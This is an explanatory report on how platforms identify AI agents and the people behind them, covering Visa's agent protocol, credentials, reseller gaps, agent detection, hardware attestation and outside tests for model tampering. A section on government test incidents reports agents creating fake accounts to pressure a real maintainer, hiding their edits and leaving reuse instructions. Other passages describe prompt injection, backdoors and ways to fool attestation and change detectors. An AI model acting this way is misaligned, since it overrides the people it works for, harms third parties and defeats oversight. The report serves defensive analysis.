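In Visa's protocol for consumers' shopping agents, Visa vouches for the agent instead of starting with the deployer. It vets agents and gives each one it approves its own signing key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. Visa keeps the matching public keys in a directory. When an agent visits a web shop, the shop can check its signature or leave this to a company such as Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites and helped to develop the protocol.

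Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* lists Cloudflare's checks, which mostly match the first two in the lamp maker's example. Cloudflare looks up the agent's public key, confirms that the request is within its time window (an hour in their sample) and rejects any request whose random number it has recently seen. It also reads a label that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, and verifies the signature. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) explains that each signature is valid for only one page of one website, so a dishonest shop could not reuse it elsewhere.

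The list has no separate step for revocation. Visa could presumably delete a key from its directory, but Cloudflare fetches a key only when it has no stored copy. A deleted key might therefore keep working until Cloudflare discarded its copy.

The deployer in this scheme is the cardholder, whom the bank that issued the card has already identified. The cardholder also sets up a passkey, a login key tied to a particular device. With the cardholder's consent, the agent can give the shop an email address, phone number or loyalty number. The shop then knows that Visa approved the agent and may know who the customer is, but only the bank has checked the customer's identity.

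Visa learns more about the company that provides the agent, though perhaps not who owns that company. An intermediary can register the company by submitting its legal name, website, city, country and contact email, and either its tax number or its identifiers at the bank that processes its card payments. Visa's instructions make the street address and a named contact optional and include no field for owners. Visa also requires other onboarding and compliance steps, which may well cover ownership.

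### The framework of Ant, Mastercard and Visa

Ant International, Mastercard and Visa (2026) plan to link each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or business, test it against security and behaviour requirements, and keep monitoring its transactions under their framework for recognising one another's trusted agents. Each network will still verify and decide for itself. So far they have agreed only to "explore opportunities to work towards common principles". Their announcement contains no specification, and no explanation of what validating an operator involves, whether this includes finding its owners, or how one network would tell the others that it had withdrawn an approval.

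The networks may also find it hard to agree on what an approval means. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Gets Its Own Payment Protocol* reported that Ant's protocol gives each agent a trust rating as well as an identity. A good rating at Ant would not necessarily satisfy Visa. Mutual recognition would spare honest companies from going through similar checks three times, but it would also encourage fraudsters to apply to the network with the weakest checks. Because each network keeps the final decision, it can limit that risk by repeating some of the checks, though this would bring back some of the duplication.

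### A shell company, a stolen key and a reseller

The sham lamp company that a criminal registered in someone else's name could pass all seven checks. It is in the company register, and its named director is a real officer who could sign for the agent if they agreed to help. GLEIF's chain would correctly show that the company deployed the agent, but not who controlled the company. A bank would still have to identify the beneficial owner, and the credential would do harm if the bank treated it as a substitute for that work.

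Issuers may also be careless. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices but often did not check them. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without, presumably because dubious sites had more to gain from one. Issuers of agent credentials could have the same problem if applicants pay them and can choose the least demanding issuer. However, once someone exposes a sham company, revoking its credential would cut off all its agents at every platform that checks it, which is much quicker than waiting for each platform to discover the fraud.

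Someone who steals a key can sign requests in the name of a real deployer. The time limit and the random number do not stop the thief, who can sign as many new requests as they like. The damage depends on which key was stolen. A thief with the agent's key can do only what the mandate allows, and only until the credential expires or the owners revoke it. A thief with the lamp maker's own key can authorise new agents and write their mandates. A thief with the issuer's key could invent deployers, and platforms would have to stop trusting everything the issuer had signed since the theft.

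The best protection is to keep the key in hardware that signs requests but never reveals the key. Terminal 3, a security company that contributed to GLEIF's paper, also separates the AI model that plans a payment from the secure hardware that carries it out. The hardware holds the keys and applies the spending rules, so someone who tricks the model cannot extract a key but could still make the model request a harmful payment, which the hardware would sign if the rules allowed it. If a cloud company runs the agent and holds its keys, a break-in there could expose the keys of many deployers at once.

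Requests that a thief signed with the lamp maker's key would also point to the lamp maker, because a signature identifies the key but not the person using it. Chan and colleagues warn that relying too much on IDs could lead to false accusations against people who lack the money or expertise to show what went wrong. They say an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation.

Resellers expose a bigger gap in these schemes. Suppose a software company with honest owners gets a credential, then rents out purchasing agents by the month to anyone with a prepaid card. One client uses an agent to buy goods with stolen card numbers. All the signatures are valid and nobody has stolen a key, but the chain ends at the reseller, and nobody has identified the client. Chan and colleagues mention chains in which one company runs a system for a second, which modifies it and offers it to a third party,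 but they leave these for later work. They also consider people who lend their IDs, and suggest that fear for their reputation may deter them. That fear is less likely to deter a company whose business is lending its ID.

Visa's rules let an intermediary called an "Agent Enabler" connect several agent providers to Visa under its own identifier, but it must register each provider and indicate in every call which one it is acting for. A similar rule could require the reseller to sign a separate credential for each client, so that the platform could tell clients apart and block one without blocking the rest. The platform would still rely on the reseller to verify its clients properly.

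Banks have a similar problem when a small foreign bank runs its customers' payments through an account at a larger bank. US rules require the larger bank to investigate the smaller one and, in some cases, the smaller bank's own foreign bank customers. Platforms could refuse credentials from resellers that do not verify their clients, and periodically audit those that do. If clients did not have separate credentials, a platform that discovered fraud by one of them would have to tolerate it or cut off all of the reseller's honest clients as well.

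### Proving that someone verified the deployer

A credential that names the lamp maker identifies it to every supplier whose prices the agent checks. Even a meaningless serial number would let websites link the agent's visits over time, as they do with cookies. If an individual's agent handles shopping, travel and medical appointments, those linked visits would reveal much of that person's daily life. Many platforms do not need the deployer's name. A glass supplier that is paid in advance may only want to know that someone has verified the deployer and could find it if something went wrong.

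The simplest solution is for an intermediary to keep the deployer's name and give the platform only a number, like a car's licence plate. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests this and compares it to the way internet providers identify a customer for a criminal investigation. The drawback is that the intermediary knows who every deployer is and may also learn which platforms their agents use.

Selective disclosure lets the deployer choose which facts in its credential to reveal. The issuer combines each fact about the lamp maker with a random number, so that nobody can guess the fact, and turns the result into a hash, a short code that can't be reversed. It then signs the list of hashes. The agent sends a platform the signed list and only the facts it needs to reveal, for example that the firm is a verified company registered in the EU. The platform hashes those facts and checks that the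 results are in the list. The firm's name stays hidden, but the signed list is the same each time, so two suppliers who compared records would see that they had dealt with the same firm.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. It lets the lamp maker prove that it holds a credential with a valid signature from a trusted issuer, without showing the credential or the signature. The lamp maker generates a fresh proof for each platform, and the proofs contain nothing that platforms could use to link them. Each proof has to include the agent's public key, or someone else could copy the proof and use it for another agent. The agent also needs a different key pair for each platform, because platforms could link its visits by a shared public key.

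Hiding the credential from the platform complicates two checks. The platform cannot look up whether a credential it never sees has been revoked, so the lamp maker must also prove that its credential is not among the revoked ones. The platform must also prevent a single verified deployer from posing as many. It can do this by requiring a code computed from the credential and the platform's own name. The code stays the same whenever that deployer returns but is different at every other platform.

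Banks would still need the customer's name. South and colleagues also object that credentials with selective disclosure need extra work before they can be revoked as dependably as ordinary logins, which have well-tested methods for this. They expect many organisations to combine such credentials with ordinary logins.

Several parties could still identify the lamp maker. With selective disclosure, the issuer can recognise its own signed list if a platform hands it over. A well-designed zero-knowledge proof prevents this, unless the designers have built in a way to recover the name. The company that hosts the agent knows whose account it runs under, and Chan and colleagues point out that hackers could steal such records and governments could demand them. The time and details of an agent's actions may also identify its user, and a supplier that delivers glass to the lamp maker's workshop has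 the address.

Some systems include a deliberate way to unmask users. zERC20, a service for private cryptocurrency transfers described in GLEIF's paper, plans to introduce "view keys". After a legally binding request, its operator could give investigators a key that reveals every payment into and out of one account, without the holder's consent and without exposing other accounts' payments. That would help the police find a criminal deployer, but users' privacy would then depend on the operator and on the courts that can give it orders.

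## Agents that do not declare themselves

A credential identifies a deployer only if the agent presents it. The payment firm's seven checks all begin with a signed request from software. If the lamp maker's agent instead used an owner's saved login to open the company's online banking in a browser, the bank would receive an ordinary customer session and run its ordinary checks for people. A platform can start agent checks only once it knows that it is dealing with an agent, and often it has no reliable way to find out.

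### How an agent comes to look like its user

Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) summarises a US court's account of how the Assistant shops. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. The browser itself requests each page from the shop, so the shop sees the customer's usual computer and a valid login.

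Agents that run in the cloud can sign their requests, according to Loosemore's *Know Your Agent* (2026), a briefing for senior managers from the consultancy Public Digital. But agents that work through the user's own browser, apps or phone may send a platform exactly what the user would send. Loosemore therefore advises organisations to treat a valid session as evidence that someone controls the account, "not proof that a human performed the action".

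An agent can present itself to a platform in one of three ways. A declared agent identifies itself as software, for example by signing its requests. A silent agent uses a person's account with their consent and gives no sign that it is software. An impersonating agent claims to be a person, for example by registering under an invented name. When a silent agent pays an invoice, the bank's file names a real customer who wanted the payment, but the bank doesn't know what limits the customer set or that software chose the payee. When an agent impersonates a person, the file names the wrong person or someone who doesn't exist, so the original KYC check has failed too.

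An agent may not declare itself simply because it has no way to do so. Birch and Hoffart, in their paper *Know your agent*, expect agents to look for a channel meant for agents and, if they find none, to use the web pages as a human customer does. The lamp maker might be happy for its agent to declare itself, but if the bank's website doesn't provide for this, the agent will log in as the owner.

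### Detecting agents

Websites used to keep software out with CAPTCHAs, puzzles that were easy for people and hard for computers. AI then learned to read the distorted text and recognise the pictures. *ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google and Cloudflare responded by scoring each visitor's behaviour instead of setting a puzzle. Google has since extended its system to agents, but it classes traffic as "agentic" from signals that the agents declare, so it does not help identify agents that declare nothing.

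Scoring behaviour also flags some people by mistake, and they make up a larger share of flagged sessions when agents are rare. Suppose a bank has a million logins a day, 20,000 of them by undeclared agents, and a detector that catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. It would flag 18,000 agents and 9,800 people, so about a third of the flagged sessions would belong to human customers. If only 2,000 of the logins were by agents, that share would be 85%. Some of those customers would probably be people with disabilities who use assistive software to operate the page.

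Correctly detecting an agent is also of limited use. Loosemore points out that bot defences cannot determine whether a real customer asked the software to cancel a contract. A bank that blocked every agent it detected would block the lamp maker's agent as well as a thief's.

Xu and colleagues turn the CAPTCHA round, with a test that agents pass and people fail. In each of three rounds, the visitor reads a dense technical story of about 500 words and has 15 seconds to submit the answer to a question about it. The later stories refer back to the earlier ones and may overturn their conclusions. A simple script fails because it cannot reason about the text, and a person fails because reading takes too long. The researchers estimate the shortest possible human time for a round by adding up the stages:

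reading (682 tokens at 5 a second) + deciding (0.35 seconds) + typing (10 tokens at 0.9 a second) ≈ 148 seconds

A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of a word. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took a median of 7.1 seconds a round, and in 18 of 20 sessions every round stayed within the 15 seconds. Some sessions ended early because it gave a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues calculated the human times from published reading and typing speeds rather than testing people. Somebody who skimmed for the answer might beat those times, but would have to be ten times faster than the estimate to close the gap between agents and people, so the gap is probably real.

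The test suits places meant only for agents, such as a marketplace where agents hire one another. It does not help a bank find undeclared agents among its customers. Passing is good evidence that a visitor is an agent, but failing does not show that the visitor is human, because software can fail too. Passing also shows only what an agent can do, so the platform still has to find out whose agent it is.

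### Asking for a person

A platform can ask for proof of a human at the steps that matter most, such as adding a new payee, instead of trying to identify agents. The proof might be a fingerprint on a registered phone, a live video check or a visit to a branch. The lamp maker's agent could then compare prices and prepare orders by itself, but an owner would have to approve each new supplier.

Proof that some person is present is much weaker than proof that the account holder approved a specific payment. To get the stronger proof, the bank shows the amount and payee on the account holder's phone, and the approval is valid only for that amount and payee. EU payment rules already require something like this for many online payments.

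Human approval can still fail because people approve requests without reading them. Someone who buys a pair of shoes through an agent will probably check the total, but an owner who receives forty requests a month, nearly all of them correct, will soon approve them by habit. If a thief had changed a supplier's bank details in the agent's memory, the owner would see a familiar company name with an unfamiliar account number and might well approve the payment. Live video is also becoming weaker evidence as AI gets better at generating faces and voices. Any check that needs a recent phone also excludes some customers.

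### Limiting the action

Loosemore recommends putting safeguards on the action itself, whoever performs it: a spending cap, a fresh request for confirmation before anything unusual or irreversible, a receipt, and a way to undo the action. When an agent declares itself, the organisation would also check the operator's signature and the user's permission, but would keep the safeguards in case someone has hijacked the agent.

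For example, the lamp maker's bank could let any session pay up to $5,000 a day, hold the first payment to a new account for 24 hours, and send a receipt to both owners' phones. The firm could then lose at most $5,000 to the altered bank details on the first day, and the owners would have a day to stop the payment. The bank would not need to know whether an agent had sent the payment.

This is the most dependable of the three responses because it doesn't rely on keeping up with increasingly capable software. But it works badly for irreversible actions, such as cryptocurrency transfers. A confirmation message is useless if it goes to an inbox that the agent manages. Caps also apply to people, so an owner who wanted to buy a $12,000 machine would have to wait or call the bank.

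Limits on single actions do not limit the total number of actions. Loosemore mentions a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service to file them. Those objections came from people, but undeclared agents could produce a similar surge.

The limits also mainly protect customers from their own agents. The criminal behind the sham lamp company would confirm every server rental and keep the receipts. A cap slows a malicious deployer down, but the other limits do very little.

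### What models have done when they needed an identity

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a benchmark of the abilities a model would need to copy itself and keep running without help. Models at the time could rent machines from cloud companies but struggled to pass KYC checks. Models have since improved so much that this result is a poor guide to what they can do now.

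A model that could pose as a person would not necessarily do so. In June 2026 AISI introduced another benchmark, RealityTest, which measures whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask. One of AISI's own tests produced much more striking evidence the following month.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran seven models through hacking exercises on simulated networks. It gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public,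 the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm but warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

Nobody had told the agent to pose as a person. Its deployer was a government institute with no wish to hide, so rewarding deployers for declaring their agents would have changed nothing. The reused accounts are a problem for checks done only at sign-up, since the agent using an account in July may not be the one that opened it. The attack failed when the maintainer rejected the code, which did not require knowing who or what had written it, and this counts in favour of controlling what agents do. However, the incident happened on GitHub, where opening an account is far easier than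 at a bank, so it does not show that Mythos 5 could have passed a bank's checks.

The model's own account of the situation was a poor safeguard. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either asked the model questions or let it continue the task from the same edited summary. With sixteen such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person, but it attacked every time it continued the task. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, when asked separately, they said that an attack would harm real people.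 A platform that asked an agent whether some conduct was acceptable could therefore get a correct answer and learn little about how the agent behaves during a task.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also created fake identities and attacked more often than two earlier OpenAI models. All these tests involved difficult hacking tasks with the filters off, so they are weak evidence about how often a shopping agent would create a fake identity.

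### Why honest deployers stay silent

Most silent agents will probably belong to honest people who want to avoid delays. A deployer who thinks only about cost will declare an agent when

F < B + p × L

where F is the yearly cost of the extra checks on declared agents, B is the value of anything the platform offers them in return, p is the chance that the platform notices a silent agent during the year, and L is what the deployer loses if it does.

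Suppose declaring its agent adds two minutes of an owner's time to each of the lamp maker's 480 orders a year. That is 16 hours, or $800 at $50 an hour. The platform offers nothing in return and has a 5% chance of noticing an undeclared agent. If it notices, it closes the account, which costs the firm $5,000. The expected cost of not declaring is therefore $250, so the lamp maker saves $550 a year by not declaring. The platform could make declaring the better choice by cutting the extra work to half a minute an order, raising its chance of detection above 16%, or offering benefits worth more than $550.

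Each deployer's choice about whether to declare its agents also affects other deployers. If nearly all honest deployers declare their agents, an undeclared agent is suspicious and worth investigating. If most don't, an undeclared agent is probably harmless, and the platform would waste its effort investigating people like the lamp maker. Early rules could therefore have lasting effects, because a platform that begins with heavy checks on declared agents may discourage honest firms from declaring theirs.

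Offering better access is the most promising way to encourage operators to declare their agents. A supplier could give declared agents its prices and stock levels as data, which is quicker for the agent than reading web pages, and a bank could give them higher limits. Fraudsters would want these benefits too, so the supplier or bank would have to check credentials properly before granting them.

Lower liability might also encourage customers to declare their agents. A bank could promise to cover the loss when a declared agent exceeds its mandate, and treat anything an undeclared agent does as the customer's own act. But few customers think about liability before they lose money, and consumer law may prevent a bank from shifting losses to them. In a dispute, the bank might also have to prove that an agent was in the session, which is hard to do.

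A platform can ban undeclared agents in its terms of service, which gives deployers a reason to declare them. If it bans all agents, deployers have a reason to hide them instead. Either ban is hard to enforce against individual customers because the platform is unlikely to detect undeclared agents. Developers are easier to find, and they often decide for all their users whether an agent identifies itself.

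### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon took that route when it sued Perplexity over the Assistant. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon accused the Assistant of entering customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, in breach of Amazon's terms. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. It found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission, even if the customers had given theirs.

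The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled that order on 4 August. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court had no earlier decision directly on the issue. The judges reasoned that the hacking law applies to a person who accesses a computer. In their view, the Assistant is a tool, so the user accesses Amazon's site, and Perplexity does not do so merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. The Californian claim failed for the same reason.

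Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in an address at checkout. Amazon answered that the Assistant does far more, and that Perplexity itself had likened it to an efficient human shopper. The judges did not choose between the comparisons. EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case, welcomed the result as legally and technically correct.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case then returned to the district court. The decision concerned only the temporary order, so Amazon could still win, and it can still set rules for agents in its terms of service. By 21 September, Amazon had filed an amended complaint (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon now says that evidence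 from Perplexity's own servers contradicts something Perplexity told the appeals court. The ruling depended on how Comet works, so new facts about that could change the outcome.

Amazon had also blocked Meta's Muse from its store. The court's reasoning may not protect Muse, which runs in the cloud rather than on the shopper's computer. Cloud agents can also sign their requests more easily than other agents, which lets shops recognise them. If shops use these signatures mainly to block agents, developers will have a good reason to build agents that run inside the customer's own browser, where a shop may not be able to tell the agent from the customer.

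## Detecting that an agent has been tampered with

The thief replaced the glass supplier's bank details in the agent's memory but left the lamp maker's owners, credential and signing key unchanged. Detecting the edit requires a record of what the agent should contain and a way to compare the running agent with that record.

### The parts of an agent

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a language model, a "harness" that turns the model's output into actions and returns the results to the model, and a "scaffold" that adds tools and memory. A tampering check needs a more detailed breakdown, because different people have the right to change different parts.

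| Part | Example of tampering | Ordinary change |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | An intruder retrains the model to favour one supplier | The AI company releases a new version |
| Instructions | A former employee deletes the rule against paying before delivery | An owner relaxes that rule for a trusted supplier |
| Memory | A thief replaces a supplier's account number | The agent notes a supplier's new price |
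| Tools and harness | An attacker swaps the payment program for one that copies invoices to a stranger | The software company fixes a bug |
| Keys | An intruder adds a signing key of their own | The owners replace a key that is about to expire |
| Host machine | Someone who has broken into the server alters the agent as it runs | The cloud company installs a security update |

A change to an agent is tampering if whoever made it had no authority to do so. The agent's files may look much the same after tampering as after an authorized change. The host machine isn't part of the agent, but anyone who controls it can alter everything that runs on it.

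It is sometimes hard to tell from outside whether a change to an agent was authorised. In 2025 the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) three times. The company blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the third, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). The employees' changes were tampering, even if their jobs gave them access to the prompt. The update was authorised but went wrong, and users could not have distinguished it from tampering.

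Checking files for unauthorized changes can miss two other problems. In a prompt injection, a supplier's web page might contain hidden instructions to pay a different account. If the agent obeys, the money goes to the wrong account although nobody has altered the agent. If the agent also saves the false account number in its memory, the change outlasts the visit to the page and counts as tampering. A check of who edited the memory file would still find nothing odd, because the agent wrote the entry itself using its normal permissions.

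The other problem is a model that was untrustworthy from the start. Someone at the developer might have trained it with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Comparing a customer's copy with the official version would not reveal the backdoor, because both would contain it.

### Hashes and signed releases

The hashes that hide facts in a credential can also serve as fingerprints for files. Changing a single digit in a large model file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

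When the software company releases a new version of the purchasing agent, it can hash every file, put the hashes in a list with the version number, and sign the list. Before the lamp maker's server starts the agent, it checks the signature, hashes its own copies of the files, and compares the results with the list. It must also check that the version is current. Otherwise an attacker could reinstall last year's release, which has a valid signature but a publicly known security hole.

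The list has to cover everything that affects what the agent does. That includes the weights, the harness and the software libraries it uses, the tools, the instructions, and settings such as how randomly the model chooses words. The list would contain the public half of the signing key. A list that covered only the weights would not reveal that the former employee had deleted a payment rule.

The lamp maker cannot hash some parts of the agent. If a tool runs on a supplier's server, the lamp maker can hash the tool's address and description but not the program itself. It also cannot hash the weights of a model that it uses through an API, because the AI company does not share them.

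Memory poses a different difficulty because it's supposed to change. The agent adds to it with every order, so its hash will differ each evening even if nobody has tampered with it. One partial solution is a log in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone else holds a copy of the latest hash, they can detect a change to any old entry. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes a commercial system in which both parties to a transaction sign a record of it and the system stores a fingerprint of the records on a blockchain. This makes old records hard to alter, but someone can still add a false new one.

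Moving the few most important facts out of ordinary memory would be more effective. If suppliers' bank details were kept in a separate file that the payment tool accepted only with an owner's signature, the thief's edit would have stopped the payment. The owners would have to sign again whenever a supplier changed banks, which is not much work for a dozen suppliers.

All of these comparisons are reliable only if the machine running them has not been compromised. An intruder who controls the server can leave the original files on the disk for hashing while running altered ones, or send the bank the hashes it expects.

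### How attestation works

Attestation gives the job of measuring the software to a chip that the intruder should not be able to control. Some processors can set aside a protected area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Software inside it is supposed to be safe even from the person who runs the machine. In simplified form, the lamp maker's agent would prove itself to the bank like this:

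1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the agent's software starts, the chip hashes it and keeps the result where the software cannot change it.
3. The bank sends a random number.
4. The chip signs the hash, the random number and a new public key that the agent's software has just created.
5. The bank checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, then looks for the hash on its list of approved releases.

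The random number stops an intruder from reusing an attestation that the machine produced before the break-in. The new public key links the attestation to later actions, because any payment order signed with the matching private key must have come from the software that the chip measured. This would go a long way towards showing that the agent now running is the one a company officer approved, a problem that GLEIF left open.

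An attestation shows the bank which software started and whether the chip's own protective software was up to date. It does not cover the quality of the agent's software or what the agent has read since startup, so an agent that obeys a prompt injection or has false bank details in its memory can still produce a valid attestation. If the model weights load after startup, the attestation covers them only if the measured software checks their hash.

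The lamp maker's agent would need two attestations, because the harness runs on a rented server and the model runs on the AI company's machines. Nvidia's recent AI chips support attestation for the model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured how much this slows a small Llama model on one chip. With 64 requests running at once, total output fell by less than 3%, although users waited 16% longer for the first word. They see adoption as the main obstacle, since providers would have to offer attestation and give outsiders a way to verify the hashes of their weights. Secrecy is not a strong reason to refuse, because a developer can publish a hash without revealing the weights.

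### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. The attacker needs physical access to the computer and inserts a device between the processor and the memory to record the traffic between them, according to SecurityWeek. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment costs less than $1,000 and that the attack came weeks after two others. The researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, including, in some cases, the keys that sign attestations, from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. They could then bypass the protection on Nvidia's AI chips and run AI models without a TEE.

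A post on an Ethereum research forum, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, adds that the attack takes about 15 minutes. The researchers forged an Intel attestation containing nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks out of scope for these products. AMD plans no update, and the post explains that an update cannot fix Intel's memory encryption.

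This is a serious weakness, because TEEs exist to let people rely on computers they do not control, as Georgia Tech's page on *TEE.fail* points out. A criminal could buy one server, extract its key, and use it to sign attestations for altered agents running anywhere, until the manufacturer found out and revoked the key.

The danger is smaller for the lamp maker, because a thief who breaks in over the internet cannot attach a device to a server in a cloud company's data centre. Attestation is therefore still good evidence when a reputable cloud company holds the machine, but poor evidence when the deployer keeps it on its own premises. The bank would need the cloud company to confirm where the chip is, since a forged attestation looks the same as a real one.

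### Testing a model from the outside

A firm that uses a model through an API usually gets neither hashes nor attestations, so it can only test the model by sending prompts and studying the answers. Researchers have worked on such tests mainly because sellers can profit by charging for an expensive model and supplying a cheaper one.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. They tested eight models at each of three resellers using LLMmap, a method that compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. Of the 24 models tested, 11 failed the test. At two of the resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

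To check how reliable these results were, the researchers built six endpoints, half of which served the advertised model. LLMmap wrongly flagged these 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. The researchers also tried model equality testing, which asks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. It missed 18.67% of substitutions and gave false alarms in 4.67% of cases. The substitutions included a small model in place of a much larger one and a non-reasoning model in place of a reasoning one. Smaller differences would probably be harder to detect.

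Cai and colleagues tested smaller differences and got much worse results. A provider can save money by quantising a model, which means storing each weight less precisely. The researchers trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of several models, but the classifiers could not tell the quantised version from the original better than chance. In earlier work, similar classifiers had told different companies' models apart about 98% of the time. Asking the model what it was did not help either, because it rarely gave its size correctly, and a hidden instruction could often make it identify itself as another model. When only 20% of the answers came from the quantised version, model equality testing flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest provider.

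A newer test, *API-TAIL* (2026), is better at detecting such mixtures. The tester runs a copy of the claimed model and calculates how surprising each answer would be coming from that model. Honest providers use different settings, which can make all the answers somewhat more surprising, so the test first corrects for any shift in the whole batch. It then counts the answers that are still far too surprising. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26 honest endpoints, and an audit cost less than 16 cents in API fees.

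The test in that study almost completely missed one substitute, the previous version of the claimed model. It never detected this substitute at a 10% share in one of the two settings, and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. The method also needs the claimed model's weights, so an outsider could not use it to check GPT or Claude.

A tester who only wants to know whether a model has changed can compare its current behaviour with its earlier behaviour. Some APIs report the probability the model gave to each of several possible next words. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and compared these probabilities over time. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training, and hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year per model. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to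 many providers' models, supplied the probabilities.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They searched for prompts after which two words are almost exactly tied as the most likely next word, so that a tiny change in the model can change which one it outputs. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One of these changes matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one.

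These change detectors are the most useful of the outside tests for finding tampering. Retraining a model to insert a backdoor usually also changes its answers to unrelated prompts slightly, so a tester can notice the change without finding the backdoor. LoRA, a lighter form of retraining, changes the weights much less and was harder for every method to detect. The detectors also react to new chips or server software, and can't distinguish these from a new model.

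A dishonest provider, or an intruder who controls its servers, can evade detection more simply by recognising the test prompts and answering them with the original model, while sending the lamp maker's real requests to the altered one. Testers can make this harder by using varied prompts that resemble ordinary work.

A bank that checks only the identity of an agent's model can miss a drop in its performance. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers, but its accuracy on a medical exam was about 37% through the resellers, compared with 84% through the official service. The researchers suspect that the resellers limited the model's reasoning to save money.

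### How many probes are enough

Some changes affect only rare inputs. Suppose a tampered agent answers differently on a share p of inputs, and a tester sends n probes drawn at random from the same kind of input. Each probe misses the change with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability

(1 − p)^n

If each probe has a 1% chance of revealing the change, the probability that 300 probes all miss it is 0.99^300, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, if each probe has probability p of revealing the change, a tester who accepts a 5% chance of missing it needs about 3/p probes. For a trigger that fires once in 100,000 inputs, that is about 300,000 probes.

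Even a trigger this rare can matter. If the lamp maker's agent calls its model 200 times for each of its 480 orders a year, it makes 96,000 calls, so the trigger would fire about once a year. If 10,000 firms used the same agent in the same way, it would fire about 10,000 times a year.

At the prices in the *API-TAIL* study, 300,000 probes would cost at most about $240, though the tester would have to repeat them after every update. Recognising the bad answers is harder than paying for the probes. If ordinary randomness makes one normal answer in 10,000 look wrong, the tester will get about 30 false alarms and only three correct alarms.

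The formula also assumes that the trigger turns up by chance, but an attacker can choose it. If the trigger is a particular ten-digit invoice number, a random ten-digit number has a 1 in 10 billion chance of matching it, and the tester would need about 30 billion probes. Testing from outside is therefore reasonable for catching a provider that cuts costs on many requests, but poor for finding a deliberate backdoor. If the tester has the hash of a clean version, comparing hashes reveals any change to the weights, however rarely it affects the answers.

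### Agents that keep changing

Suppose a company lets its agent rewrite its own instructions every night, using what it learned that day, so the hash of the instructions changes daily. If the company approves all rewrites in advance, every new version is authorised, including any it would have rejected. If it must approve each version separately, it has 365 to review a year and will soon approve them without reading them.

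A better arrangement divides the agent's instructions into two parts. The owners sign a fixed part, which contains the spending limits and the rule that only they can add suppliers. The agent may rewrite the rest, such as its notes on which supplier answers quickly, and the harness logs each version. Attestation can then show that the approved harness is running with the approved fixed part. It can't show whether a prompt injection influenced a rewrite, because that rewrite would also look like the agent's normal work. For the part the agent rewrites, a tampering check can do little more than preserve the evidence, so the bank also has to watch what the agent does.

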